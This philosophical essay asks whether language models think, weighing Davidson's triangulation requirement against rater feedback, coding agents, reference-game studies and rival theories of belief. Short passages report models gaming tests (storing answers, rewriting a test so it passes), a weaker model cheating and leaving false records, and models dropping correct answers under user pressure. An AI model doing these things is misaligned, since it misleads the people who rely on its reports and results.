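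Hattiangadi and Schoubye also object to the comparison with photocopies. They agree that a photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is meaningful, but only because the machine preserves what Carson meant. They argue that a language model does not preserve meaning. They imagine a community whose language has the same grammar as English but quite different meanings. If its texts had the same statistical patterns as ours, a model trained on them would end up with the same weights, like the model on the planet with cogs. So the model responds to the patterns rather than the meanings.

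But the same is true of a photocopier. If that community had a book with the same marks as *Silent Spring*, the machine would copy both books in the same way, and each copy would mean what its original meant, even though the machine does not respond to meaning. The example therefore cannot show that a model's outputs have no inherited meaning unless it also shows this of photocopies. Unlike a photocopier, a model writes new sentences, but Lederman and Mahowald offer an explanation of how those could inherit meaning.

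Hattiangadi and Schoubye still have to explain why the outputs seem meaningful and are so useful. They say that readers give the outputs an "ersatz meaning" by pretending that a competent speaker wrote them. If someone asks whether any mammals can fly and the model replies that a bat can, the reader takes "bat" to mean the animal, because otherwise the answer would be irrelevant and obviously false. Readers surely do this, but they do it with human writers too, and it doesn't explain why the pretence works so much better with a language model than with marks left by ants. The natural explanation is that people have used these words to talk about bats and other animals, and the model learned from what they said. This also distinguishes the model from the frog, whose croak predicts rain but doesn't depend on anyone's use of the word "rain".

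### From meaningful words to a thinker

Verheggen gave up the idea that one person could fix the meanings of another's words, because she thinks that a speaker who cannot herself tell correct from incorrect uses is no different from an automaton. Her reason would also count against the similar idea that the writers of the training text supply this understanding on the model's behalf, even though they knew that they could be wrong and could tell a dog from a fox. The idea she gave up would not have covered pretraining anyway, because it required the two people to interact. The writers never responded to the model's output, and most of them did not know that the model would exist.

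Verheggen's reply to another critic, Alexander Miller, helps explain why she is so strict. She thinks that meaning something by a word involves a continuing commitment to using it in certain ways. If a speaker no longer cares whether they use "sunny" as its meaning requires, Verheggen says, the word stops meaning *sunny* for them. The word still has that meaning in English, and would have it on a photocopy of a weather forecast, even though the photocopier has no commitment to using it in any particular way.

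Defenders of inherited meaning can therefore agree that a model may be an automaton and still hold that its words mean something. Lederman and Mahowald distinguish what a speaker refers to from what a particular written word refers to, and they claim derivative meaning only for the word. Wheeler's thermostat is clearly an automaton, but what it displays can be true. He adds that whether ChatGPT understands a question is irrelevant to whether its answer has a truth-value. Verheggen's objection therefore counts against the idea that the model itself means something by its words, but not against the third step, at least on the ordinary view that a recorded announcement can be true.

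A more ambitious reply is that the training text contains disagreements as well as their results. On a gardening forum, one person posts a photograph of a wasp, another says that it is a hoverfly because it has only two wings, and the first looks again and agrees. A model that learns from many such exchanges might learn to distinguish what people believe from what is true. It may do so, but the inherited meanings of its words do not establish this, so one would have to examine what the model can do. On Verheggen's account, the gardeners have the concept of objectivity because they have settled such disagreements about things they could both see, whereas the model has only the record of what they wrote.

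The argument therefore supports the conclusion that a text-only model's outputs are meaningful, with some doubt about invented names and words like "that", but it does not show that the model thinks. That would require a fifth step, that anything with a place in the practice of using words has thoughts. This is false, because a dictionary has a place in the practice but no thoughts. Its words inherit their meanings from how people use them, and people consult it when they disagree about a word. A language model can do far more than a dictionary, such as answer a question nobody has asked before, and this may be evidence that it thinks. But that evidence comes from the model's abilities, not from inherited meaning, which a dictionary has just as fully. Davidson's requirement concerns the thinker's own history, so someone who accepts it and believes that a model thinks has to show that the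 model has done some triangulating itself.

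## The case that feedback, conversation and joint tasks meet the requirement

If a model has itself triangulated, it probably did so after pretraining, when people began responding to what it wrote. Raters judge its answers, users talk with it, and programmers work with it on files that both can open.

### What a rater's choice teaches

A user asks whether hoverflies can sting, and a model produces two answers. Answer A is that they can't, and answer B is that they can, but only mildly. In feedback training, raters see both answers and choose the one they think is better. Answer A is right, because hoverflies can't sting, though many have stripes like a wasp's. A rater who has always avoided hoverflies may still choose B.

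People can't rate every answer a model gives during training, so developers fit a reward model, a second network that takes in a question and an answer and puts out a score, r. A formula connects the scores with the raters' choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Here exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. Only the difference between the scores matters, and two answers with the same score each have a probability of one half. If three out of four raters choose B, the formula fits their choices best when r(B) is about 1.1 higher than r(A), because exp(1.1) is about 3 and 1/(1 + 3) is a quarter. An algorithm fits the reward model to many thousands of choices at once, so the reward model can also score answers that nobody has rated. Developers then train the language model to give answers with high scores. In this example, it would become more likely to tell people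 that hoverflies sting.

In feedback training, unlike pretraining, people respond to the model's own words. Raters react to what the model wrote, and their reactions lastingly change its weights. That goes some way towards mutual response. But if the question is about hoverflies, the raters may have seen some, while a text-only model has only the question and the score. A careful rater will look hoverflies up, and then the facts do affect the score, but the model receives the same kind of number whether the rater looked them up or guessed. The score can also depend on things unrelated to the question. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (2025), a study of misunderstandings between people and models, mentions the criticism that reward models favour longer responses and so encourage wordy answers.

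A defender can point out that the child in the yard also began by learning from approval, at the stage Davidson called conditioning. But she and the adult could both see the terrier, and once she could talk, she could tell him he was wrong about an animal. A model in feedback training cannot dispute a score, and the raters are no longer involved when the reward model scores its answers. Like Davidson's pupil, the model learns only which answers other people dislike.

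### When a program gives the verdict

Developers also use rewards that don't depend on a rater's judgment. If a model has to write a program that alphabetizes names, a computer can run the program on several lists and give a reward only if it sorts every list correctly. In mathematics, the model can write a proof in a formal language. A program called a proof checker then tests whether each step follows by fixed rules, and a flawed proof gets no reward, however persuasive it is.

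These rewards come much closer to letting the object itself determine whether an answer is correct, but they depend on the quality of the tests. A program that stored the right answers for the test lists would earn the full reward and fail on every other list. This is less of a problem with a proof checker, but the checker can only confirm that a proof establishes the statement as written, which may not be the statement its writer had in mind.

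Verheggen would object that nobody else is responding to the proof. The model's position differs somewhat from that of her creature alone in the yard, because the checker can reject any proof the model produces. But the checker applies rules that people wrote, and Verheggen denies that anyone can distinguish right from wrong for a thinker. Using a proof checker avoids letting raters' approval decide what is correct, but it also removes the other people whom rater feedback involves.

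### What lasts after a conversation

In a conversation, the model has a partner again. If a user calls her old van "the beast", the model will follow when she uses the name later. Its weights do not change while they talk, but it computes each new token from the conversation so far, so it can use the name as long as the earlier messages are there. A new chat starts without them. Some products save notes from one chat and insert them into the next, and developers may train a later model on old transcripts. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) points out that earlier studies of shared understanding looked at single interactions, so they did not test whether that understanding survives being turned into notes. Even one chat can exceed the amount of text a model can take in, which is one reason Sterken and Kirkpatrick (2025), in *Conversational Alignment with Artificial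 Intelligence in Context*, suspect that current models cannot fully converse as people do.

Some of what Davidson wrote suggests that the interpretation a hearer forms in a conversation doesn't need to last. Quandt (2022), in *AI in society*, applies triangulation to teams of people and machines and explains Davidson's distinction between a hearer's prior and passing theories. Her prior theory is the knowledge of words and grammar that she brings to a conversation, and her passing theory is the interpretation she forms as the other person speaks. In Shakespeare's *Much Ado About Nothing*, a constable announces that his men have "comprehended" two "auspicious" persons. A hearer can tell that he means "apprehended" and "suspicious", and she may never need that interpretation again. For Davidson, communication succeeds if the speaker's and hearer's passing theories agree.

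But that describes what people do once they can think. Davidson held that to be able to think at all, they need a history, and that history must have a lasting effect on them. A woman who forgets every conversation overnight can still think, because conversations long ago gave her abilities that she has kept. A model keeps nothing from its chats unless developers train on them. It learned to follow talk about the beast in training, so a chat can display this skill but can't be its source. A defender must either count later training on transcripts or say that one long conversation is enough history. Verheggen asks for many exchanges but sets no minimum, so the second answer may be defensible.

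### How well models build common ground

Even if a chat has no lasting effect, the two parties may respond to each other during it. Researchers study this as common ground, the information that people in a conversation presume they share. In an example from Sterken and Kirkpatrick, "We should go there" makes sense after someone has praised a particular restaurant, but not as an opening remark. People maintain common ground by asking what the other person meant, confirming that they have understood, and correcting misunderstandings.

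Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, report that models made far fewer such moves than humans in the chat logs analysed in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, and that early failures predicted later trouble. But asking more questions would not necessarily bring the object into the conversation. *Is That Clear?* (2026) raises the possibility that people who have answered a model's clarifying questions feel understood and so check its answer less, even when it is wrong.

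Reference games, in which one player describes a picture and the other picks it out, test common ground more directly. Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, used tangrams, ambiguous figures made of simple shapes. Both players had the same ten figures and took turns describing them. Each figure came up five times over 50 rounds, and after every round both players saw whether the choice had been right. Pairs of people went from 81 per cent correct in the first ten rounds to 93 per cent in the last ten, while their descriptions shrank from 20 words to 6. Two copies of GPT-5, an OpenAI model, went from 56 to 99 per cent but kept using more than 50 words per description. Pairs made up of a person and GPT-5 started at 54 per cent and reached only about 70.

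Style explains some of the difference. People tended to say what a figure looked like, such as an ice skater, while GPT-5 relied much more on describing shapes. Jones and colleagues therefore told it to use short comparisons, such as "leaping dancer". Mixed pairs became slightly more accurate but still did much worse than pairs of people. Another result bears directly on mutual response, because a player who takes account of her partner should keep a description that worked and change one that failed. The players generally did this, but when GPT-5 described figures to a person, it did so reliably only with the new instructions.

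Zeng and colleagues got a worse result with a harder game. A director described 12 baskets in order, and a matcher, who could ask questions, had to find them among 16. Each pair played four rounds with the same baskets. Of the 89 pairs, only those made up of two people improved significantly, with accuracy rising from about 80 to over 90 per cent. One of these pairs came to call a basket "scary rodent". When the model GPT-5.2 directed a person, accuracy began at 85 per cent and fell by about 15 percentage points a round.

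Zeng and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.2 showed no ability to build common ground, but their evidence does not support so strong a conclusion. The model's accuracy fell partly because it began describing the baskets in the wrong order, which is more like losing its place than misunderstanding its partner. They had also switched off its reasoning, the text a model can write to work through a problem before answering. In a few extra games between two copies of the model with reasoning switched on, the pairs got at least 11 of the 12 baskets right in the last round.

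Those games don't prove that models have common ground either, because two copies of a model may describe a basket alike without having agreed on anything. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026) compares real pairs of models with artificial pairs that have no history together, and concludes that models can succeed at tangrams without forming agreements specific to their partner. But training can help models form conventions. Jones and colleagues report in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025) that models formed them with human listeners after training that rewarded both success and brevity. In *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025), training on ordinary human conversations also helped, although the models had not practised the game.

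Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, tested 18 current models in small teams. Each of their 240 tasks contained a scripted difficulty, such as a teammate who has the deciding fact but doesn't realise it matters. They scored a model only on tasks it could solve alone when given all the facts, so that any failure would reflect its teamwork. The best overall score was 82.2 out of 100. The leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic passed between 74 and 94 per cent of the tests that required drawing information out of a teammate, and they almost always refused unsafe shortcuts. But when a teammate on their own side pressed for a particular split in a negotiation, these models reached the best deal for the team only 14 per cent of the time.

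Models sometimes give up correct answers when a user objects, but that is different from compromising over how to divide things. In these tests, the leading models usually found out what their partners knew and stood firm about safety. But the partners were scripts and other models, so the scores are only indirect evidence about how models respond to people.

A sceptic could accept all these results and still deny that the models are cooperating. In *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, Almotahari (2025) argues that a cooperative speaker respects the hearer, that is, she is disposed to give the hearer's goal its proper weight when deciding what to say, and to act accordingly. On this account, anyone who benefits from such respect ought to return it. But we owe language models no such respect, so they can't be showing any to us, and they therefore neither cooperate nor assert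 anything.

Someone who suspects that models have minds may not accept that we owe them nothing. Respect is also not one of Davidson's conditions. A swindler who wants his victim to misjudge a painting still has to respond to the painting and to her reactions to it. Almotahari shares the view that uncooperative speech is possible only where people regularly cooperate, but this concerns the swindler's community and does not show that he can't triangulate.

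### A user, an agent and a bug

In a text-only chat, the two parties can inspect only each other's words. In software work, a language model used as a coding agent can also open files, run programs and read the results.

A firm's invoices for 29 February 2024 are printing with the date 1 March. The user thinks the database has stored the wrong date. The agent replies that the fault is in the code that prints dates. The agent writes a test that passes 29 February 2024 to the printing code without using the database. The user agrees that if the date prints correctly, the printing code is not the cause. The test prints 29 February. The agent then opens the database record, finds 1 March there and tells the user that she was right.

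The test result is a common cause because the user and the agent are both responding to the same run of the same program, though she sees the result on a screen and the agent receives it as text. They have also responded to each other, since the agent wrote the test because the user disagreed, and she accepted it as a fair way to decide. The result went against the agent, and neither of them could have changed it by insisting otherwise. It is harder to tell whether the agent understood that it had been wrong or only produced the words that usually follow such a result.

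The user is necessary even though the agent could have run the test alone, because the test shows only what the code prints. Whether 1 March is a mistake depends on what the date on an invoice is for, and some firms might want the date of payment. The user and the agent have to agree on which date the invoice should show, and running the code shows whether it prints that date. Verheggen made the same division in the case of the child, the adult and the animal beside the shed.

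One sceptical reply is that an agent can tamper with a test's result, for instance by rewriting the test so that it passes. A test that the agent is willing to fake can't settle a disagreement between the agent and the user. Wu and colleagues had models take over work from a weaker model that had cheated on the tests or left a false record. The leading models' pass rate fell from 97 to 81 per cent, so they usually, but not always, repaired the work and reported it honestly.

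The sceptic can also object that the agent shares the files with the user but not the invoices or the days of February. Verheggen requires triangulation for only some of a speaker's words. If exchanges like this one fix the meanings of any of the agent's words, they probably fix those of words like "file", "run" and "error". A child could learn "walrus" from the description "large sea animal with tusks", but it is hard to see how anyone could learn "dog" from a description built from words like "file" and "error".

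This exchange also leaves no lasting history in the agent, because it doesn't change the agent's weights. Developers do train agents on large numbers of programming tasks, using test results as rewards. That training gives the agents a lasting history of feedback from running programs, but it need not involve a user who disagrees.

### A photograph of an animal

A photograph would do more than any number of files to fix what a model means by "dog". Suppose a user uploads a picture taken at dusk and says that the neighbour's dog has got into her yard. A model that accepts images replies that the animal looks like a fox. She enlarges the picture, they both pick out a thick tail with a white tip, and she agrees.

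This closely resembles the dispute beside the shed, but it raises the distance problem again. In the yard, the animal was the nearest thing the adult and the child shared. The user and the model also share the photograph, which is nearer than the fox. Applied strictly, the argument implies that the model's word "fox" is about a pattern in pictures.

People looking at a photograph of a fox together can talk about the fox, but they have met animals elsewhere. When a user and a model share a photograph, the user can also go outside and find that it misled them both. A model could do something similar if it had a camera it could move. Each new position would give it a different picture of the same fox, and since the user would be looking at the fox too, the fox would be the nearest common cause of their responses.

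A shared view helps people and models work together. In *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) paired 40 people with GPT-4.1, an older model that accepts images. A helper who could see a pattern of four pieces told a worker with 24 pieces how to build it. In half the pairs, the helper also received snapshots of the worker's progress, and these pairs built the pattern correctly more often. But neither group made fewer mistakes over four puzzles that used the same pieces. One participant told the model to rotate a cream-coloured piece by 90 degrees, and had to repeat the instruction in the next puzzle. The snapshots made mistakes easier to notice, but the model did not reliably apply a correction in later puzzles.

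### Learning from a listener's reaction

In *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze*, Wright and Suhr (2026) trained a model to describe the thing inside a red box in a photograph, rewarding it according to where its words would make a listener look. A second model, trained on nearly 17,000 recordings of people's eye movements, predicted where a listener would be looking after each word. In one version, the model received a reward for each word that brought the predicted gaze closer to the box. For example, if the gaze started 200 pixels from the box, then "man" brought it to 120 pixels and "pink" brought it inside, the rewards would be 0.4 (80/200) for "man" and 0.6 (120/200) for "pink".

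Wright and Suhr then tested the descriptions on people. Before this training, listeners found the right thing 75.2 per cent of the time, and the descriptions averaged 15.4 words. The version just described did about as well, at 75.5 per cent, with an average of 4.0 words. Another version, which gave a reward if the gaze reached the box at any point, had a success rate of 80.0 per cent with 9.5 words. Training with a listener model that only pointed to its final choice raised success to 86.0 per cent, but the descriptions averaged 18.1 words. Descriptions written by people had a success rate of 92.5 per cent with 3.4 words.

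In this training, a listener's reaction to a visible object changes the speaker's weights, as mutual response and a lasting history would require. But the red box marks the object for the speaker in advance, and a model that estimates human gaze stands in for the listener. It can't object that the speaker has described the wrong man, so the two never have a disagreement to settle.

Taniguchi, Hashimoto and Ishikawa (2026), in *From joint attention to shared symbols*, simulate two agents that start with no agreed words. The agents observe the same object from different angles, and each sorts its observations into private categories. One agent proposes a word for the object. The other compares how well its own observation fits the proposed word and its current one. It accepts a word that fits better, and it accepts a word that fits only a third as well one time in three. The agents then swap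 roles.

Over 16 runs in an artificial world of 256 objects in four categories, the agents' words on average came to match the categories better when the listener checked proposals against its own view than when it accepted every proposal or when the agents did not communicate. An experiment with images of ten scanned objects gave a similar result. This is much as Davidson would have expected.

However, the simulation has built into it most of what Davidson wanted to explain. The two agents always observe the same object, so the distance problem does not arise. The artificial world already has four categories, and the agents have four words for them, which removes most of the aspect problem. Taniguchi and colleagues acknowledge that they do not explain how the agents become aware of attending to something together or come to intend to communicate.

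### Triangulation by degrees

Quandt proposes treating triangulation between people and machines as a matter of degree. The central idea, "convergent cause", is that each party responds to an object in light of the other's response to it. A robot vacuum cleaner may steer around chairs and stop when its owner speaks, but its response to the chairs doesn't depend on how the owner responds to them. The coding agent comes much closer, because the user's disagreement about the bug led it to write the test. Quandt still places a threshold at language, where responding to things becomes thinking about them, but expects machines to approach it gradually as they work in teams with people.

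Quandt would measure this progress partly by how readily people presume that a machine's behaviour expresses an intention, and how they adjust their own behaviour in response. This is a poor guide to whether a machine triangulates, though it may be a good way to study teams. In the tangram game, 59 per cent of people who played with GPT-5 under its new instructions thought their partner was human, but Jones and colleagues found that these pairs were still much less accurate than pairs of people.

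If triangulation is a matter of degree, a model might also meet the conditions in separate settings, getting mutual response from raters, verdicts from proof checkers and common causes from photographs. These might add up to what Davidson required if Ludwig is right to separate what fixes a thought's content from what supplies the concept of objectivity. If Verheggen is right that the two depend on each other, a model would have to meet all the conditions in the same exchanges. Developers could try to arrange this by training an agent on a long series of tasks in which people dispute its claims, both sides inspect the thing in question, and what they find changes the agent's weights.

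## The case that thought does not need triangulation

If Davidson was wrong about what thought requires, a developer would not have to meet his conditions to build a thinking machine, and failing them would not show that a model or a dog cannot think. Ludwig (2020), in *Triangulating on Thought and Norms*, disputes the central claim of the requirement. He grants, for the sake of argument, that the thoughts of a creature that had always been alone could have no definite content, but argues that company would not make their content definite.

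### Robin and Friday

Ludwig and Verheggen disagree about Robin, a solitary English speaker who in this version is an exact physical duplicate of you. A quantum fluke forms Robin out of sand, sea water and coconuts, and Robin wakes up alone on a desert island. Robin behaves just as you would if someone had carried you there in your sleep. One day Robin seems to pick blackberries, and a few days later returns to a bare bush and makes sounds like "Damn, I thought there were more berries here". Robin seems sure that it is the same bush, because it stands by a rock shaped like a duck's head. Ludwig writes "seems" to leave open whether any thought lies behind the behaviour.

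On another island, a second Robin appears, and so does Friday, a duplicate of your best friend. They meet and become inseparable. When they come to a bare bush, Robin makes the same sounds as before, but Friday seems to disagree. Friday seems to say that the bush they picked last week was next to a rock that looked like a rabbit. Verheggen thinks this kind of dispute can give two people the concept of objectivity.

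It is easiest to interpret the first Robin as a speaker of English. If a lone creature's behaviour leaves its thoughts undetermined, some radically different interpretation must also fit everything Robin does and would do, including what Robin would say to a visitor. The same must be true of Friday before the two meet. Ludwig sees no reason why these strange interpretations should stop fitting their behaviour once Robin and Friday are together. The two strange interpretations should fit each other as well as the ordinary ones do.

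Quine showed how this could happen when he pointed out that "Gavagai" might stand for a brief stage in a rabbit's life rather than for a rabbit. Suppose we interpret "bush" in the same way for both islanders. Robin then says that this bush-stage belongs to the same series as the one they picked from last week, and Friday denies it. They look for the rock, which settles the dispute as well as it did before. So settling the dispute does not rule out the strange interpretation.

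Ludwig concludes that if Robin's behaviour does not determine what Robin thinks, the pair's behaviour doesn't either, and Davidson must give up the assumption that facts of this kind determine what anyone thinks. If Robin's behaviour does determine what Robin thinks, Davidson can still hold that a thinker must be *able* to speak to others and interpret them, but not that it must ever have done so.

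That weaker requirement would still exclude dogs. It would help a robot switched on this morning, because the robot's lack of a past would no longer count against it. It would help a text-only model less, because the model could discuss the rock but could never walk over with Friday to look at it, as Robin could.

### Telling the story from within

Verheggen replies that Ludwig uses the wrong test. He compares two patterns of behaviour as a detached observer who has not yet decided whether anyone on the islands thinks, and she denies that anyone can explain thought from that position. She says we have to tell the story "from within", by considering the exchanges in which people actually engage. We would grant from the start that the people in the story have thoughts, and then ask, as she did about the creature alone in the yard, whether they could have the concept of objectivity. She thinks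 two people who talk could have it and a creature that has always been alone could not.

Ludwig's objection relies only on a claim Davidson accepted, that creatures cannot differ in what they think without some difference in their surroundings or in what they do or would do. Ludwig says he isn't asking Davidson to explain thought in terms of anything simpler. Davidson never promised such an explanation, so he does not have to identify, in a neutral description of Robin and Friday, what turns behaviour into thought. The pair do differ from the solitary Robin, since they have met and argued, and Ludwig asks why that difference should matter so much.

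Verheggen's answer is least convincing when we tell the story from the solitary Robin's point of view. If Robin has thoughts, Robin can decide that this is the wrong bush, spend the day looking for the right one and go to bed hungry. Ludwig remarks that acting on a wrong decision often shows that it was wrong, and he mentions rechecking a calculation after relying on it has led to trouble. Verheggen would say that Robin alone decides what the hunger shows. But Robin and Friday also have to decide what the rock shows, and they could both get it wrong. Her reply works only if settling a question with another person can give someone the idea of objective truth in a way that settling it with the world alone cannot, and Ludwig doubts this.

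The reply therefore explains why someone who already accepts Davidson's view can reject Ludwig's test, but it gives nobody else a reason to accept the view. The triangulation requirement is too uncertain to be the only reason for denying that a model thinks.

### Belief without a second speaker

Philosophers who attribute beliefs to language models often draw on Davidson without requiring a second speaker. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein count him among the main interpretationists, who attribute beliefs and desires wherever these explain behaviour well. Goldstein and Levinstein keep Davidson's idea that a system must have beliefs and desires together, since its beliefs help to explain its actions only if it also wants something. They do not ask whether the system has ever discussed an object with anyone.

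Goldstein and Levinstein's most striking example is the coding agent. It can divide a large job into parts, write a plan, run tests and try something else when the plan fails, so it is natural to say that it has beliefs about the files and intends to change them. But they point out that the user sets its goals, that it usually begins each session with no memory of the last, and that its training may have left it with a patchwork of tendencies instead of a coherent set of desires. They consider instability the most serious threat to attributing beliefs and desires to models, because a small change in the wording of a request can change what a model does. One possible reply is that each conversation produces a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. Goldstein and Levinstein leave the question open.

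Keith Frankish, a British philosopher, starts from the same idea in *What Are Large Language Models Doing?* (2024). He thinks attributing beliefs to a model helps us predict its replies, but he finds it implausible that the model is trying to communicate. So he credits it with a single desire, to play what he calls the chat game by giving suitable replies. This keeps Davidson's method of interpretation but does not treat the model as a speaker who means something by its words. Davidson would probably have objected to the single desire as well, as he did with the chess machine.

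Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue in *Going Whole Hog* that ChatGPT has a mind much like ours, and that showing this is much easier than other philosophers make it. Anyone can observe, they say, that ChatGPT understands questions and answers them. Something that reliably gives correct answers on a subject knows about it, and therefore has beliefs about it. Answering is also an action, actions have intentions behind them, and intentions involve goals. Cappelen and Dever keep Davidson's view that mental states are connected, but use the connections only as evidence. Seeing one part of a mind gives us good reason to expect the rest, whether or not the parts could exist separately.

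When a critic says that ChatGPT lacks something a mind needs, Cappelen and Dever reply either that a mind doesn't need it or that ChatGPT has it. For example, Bender and Koller hold that learning a language relies on joint attention. Cappelen and Dever answer that some animals may use language without obviously having the abilities that joint attention involves. This would not persuade Davidson, who thought that only humans have language. Their second reply resembles a detective's reasoning. A detective who has strong evidence that Smith shot Jones, and who is told that the killer must have owned a gun, can conclude that Smith owned one. Similarly, if belief requires triangulation and ChatGPT clearly has beliefs, ChatGPT must have triangulated.

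The detective's reasoning is only as good as the evidence against Smith. Cappelen and Dever's evidence about ChatGPT is billions of conversations in which people have found that it understands them. But, as with Davidson's hidden object, more conversations through the same screen won't show whose thought produced the answers. Correct answers to questions nobody had considered before are better evidence.

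### Reading beliefs from the inside

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, adapts radical interpretation to machines. As he describes it, Davidson's interpreter works only from behaviour. The philosopher David Lewis gave his interpreter all the physical facts about a man, Karl, from which to work out what Karl believes, wants and means. Chalmers proposes to start from the computational facts about an AI system, such as its weights, internal activity and history, together with relevant facts about its environment. We already have access to nearly all the computational facts, which we never have with a person.

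Chalmers hopes that researchers will eventually be able to build a "thought log", a running list of what a system believes and wants. For a system playing chess, the log might record the goal of winning, then 80 per cent confidence that a certain queen move would win, then the goal of making that move. He does not expect this soon. Current methods usually detect single concepts or test for one proposition at a time, and they are poor at distinguishing what a system believes from what it wants.

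Chalmers keeps Davidson's project of working out a subject's attitudes from facts that don't mention them, but he doesn't require the subject to converse with anyone, or even to have a mind. Anyone who doubts that machines have beliefs can speak of "generalized propositional attitudes", which a thermostat has when it represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70. This is close to McCarthy's 1979 view, and Davidson could accept both because an entry in a thought log can be false without the system having any idea that it could be. Chalmers thinks that disputes about which of these states is really belief are at least partly verbal. He is right about the word "belief", but whether a system can recognise its own mistakes is not a verbal question.

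### Thinking by association

On a middle view, models may think but do not reason. This view began as a reply to Daniel Stoljar and Zhihe Vincent Zhang, who argued in 2024 that ChatGPT does not think. *How LLMs Might Think* (Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager, 2026) sets out Stoljar and Zhang's argument in two premises. The first is that if language models think, they are rational, meaning that most of their inferences are correct. The second is that if they think, they are not rational, because they move from premises about words to conclusions about the world. For example, a model would go from the fact that "Paris" tends to follow "the capital of France is" to a belief about a city. The conclusion is that language models do not think.

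Gottlieb and colleagues reject the first premise. A teacher who finds a bad inference in a student's work still takes the student to have made one. Likewise, a model that reasoned badly would still be reasoning, and therefore thinking. This is clearly right about single mistakes, but less clearly right about a system that never gets anything right, because Davidson held that error is possible only against a background of success. Davidson would have accepted the first premise and questioned the second, which assumes that the premises a model reasons from are only about words. Defenders of inherited meaning would question it too.

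Even if models do not reason badly, they might not reason at all. Gottlieb and colleagues suggest that if models think, they probably do it only by association, with one thought prompting another. They test for association by asking what can break the link between the two thoughts. Someone who vomits after eating poisoned fish may feel sick at the smell of it for years. Telling her that the poison was to blame won't help, because the link does not respond to reasons. It responds to extinction, in which she repeatedly smells the fish without getting sick, and to counterconditioning, in which the smell is paired with something pleasant.

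Gottlieb and colleagues argue that training changes models in just two ways, extinction and counterconditioning. Suppose a model has learned only the sentence "colorless green ideas sleep furiously", so that it always follows "sleep" with "furiously". Training it on Wikipedia, where the two words rarely occur together, weakens the link by extinction. Counterconditioning occurs when raters give low scores to the reply "that's a stupid question" and the model stops producing it. Gottlieb and colleagues compare this to teaching a dog to stay in the yard with a shock collar.

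Conversation is the obvious exception. A model that calls Baltimore the capital of Texas may well correct itself when a user tells it that Baltimore isn't in Texas, which looks like responding to a reason. Gottlieb and colleagues argue that it isn't, because acting for a reason requires believing it, and a model's beliefs would be stored in its weights, which do not change during a chat.

This is the weakest step in Gottlieb and colleagues' argument. Goldstein and Levinstein distinguish lasting beliefs, which would be in the weights, from passing ones, which would be in the network's activity and can change during a conversation. A person who forgets every conversation overnight can still change her mind during the day because she hears a good argument. Gottlieb and colleagues count passing judgements as thoughts, so they need to explain why such a judgement could not be a model's reason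 for correcting itself.

People often say about animals what Gottlieb and colleagues say about models. They say the dog in the collar has only come to associate the edge of the yard with pain, and does not believe that it is dangerous. Cameron Buckner, whose work Gottlieb and colleagues discuss, doubts that the line between association and inference is so sharp. Some lions have learned that giraffes, which they normally avoid, are safe to attack when stuck in a sandy riverbed. When a lioness compares what she sees with earlier hunts and decides whether this is the same sort of case, Buckner counts that as a simple inference. It is still an inference if the sand turns out to be slightly too shallow and the giraffe kicks her. By this standard, a model that sorts new cases by their similarity to old ones may be making inferences too.

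Davidson would have said that the dog and the lioness learn without thinking. Gottlieb and colleagues use "thinking" more broadly, and they assume that a model's states represent the world, which the triangulation argument questions. They also accept that associating lawyers with being unscrupulous is not the same as judging that they are unscrupulous. A purely associative mind could therefore move from thought to thought without ever giving one up because someone had shown it to be false.

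### What has to replace triangulation

Davidson's requirement applies to every thinker, so anyone who rejects it for language models can't use it to deny that dogs think. People who already believe that dogs think have no reason to object to this consequence. Cappelen and Dever welcome it, and ask how a dog could know where its food bowl is if knowledge is too sophisticated for a model. Chalmers extends his generalized attitudes to a mouse with a map-like representation of places. Someone could still hold that models think and dogs don't, because thought requires language, but they would need an argument that doesn't depend on triangulation.

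The greater difficulty is that the distance and aspect problems need another solution. One response is that they don't need solving. The triangulation argument assumes that something else must determine what a thought is about, and Ludwig asks what justifies this assumption. Davidson argued that language is public, so the evidence for what people mean, and therefore for what they think, must be open to any interpreter. But this applies to all thought only if thought requires language, and the argument for that relies on the same assumption. Verheggen says she cannot find an argument for the assumption in Davidson's writings, but she defends it as good method, arguing that philosophers should not give up too soon on explaining what thought consists in. Someone who takes it as a basic fact that a thought is about something avoids both problems, but cannot tell whether a language model's states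 are about anything.

A more informative answer to the distance problem appeals to what a state is for. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss toads, which have perceptual states that respond to small, dark, moving objects. Natural selection favoured toads with these states because they caught more flies, which explains why the states are about things in front of the toad and not about its retinas. For a language model, the equivalent of natural selection is training, which keeps the weights that predict text well. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that keeping track of the world may be a means to that end. A sceptic can reply that training rewards the right word, so the model's states are about words.

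Researchers have investigated this with the board game Othello. As Goldstein and Levinstein recount, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves, without telling it the rules or showing it a board. From the model's internal activity, they could tell whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. To test whether the model itself represented the board, or their decoding program had worked it out from a record of the moves, they altered the activity to match a different board. The model's predictions changed to suit the new position, so it was evidently using a representation of the board. This does not show that a model's word "dog" is about dogs, however, because the moves in Othello completely determine the position, whereas no text determines what is in my yard.

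A lone creature with a body has another way of solving the distance problem. It can look at a table, walk round it, look again and touch it, and the table is what these experiences have in common. Ludwig suggests that in this way a creature can triangulate with itself. A dog or a robot can examine a table in this way, but a text-only model cannot. Ludwig also doubts that adding a second person solves the problem any better. When two people watch television together, the nearest cause they share is the light in front of the screen, but that light is not what they are talking about.

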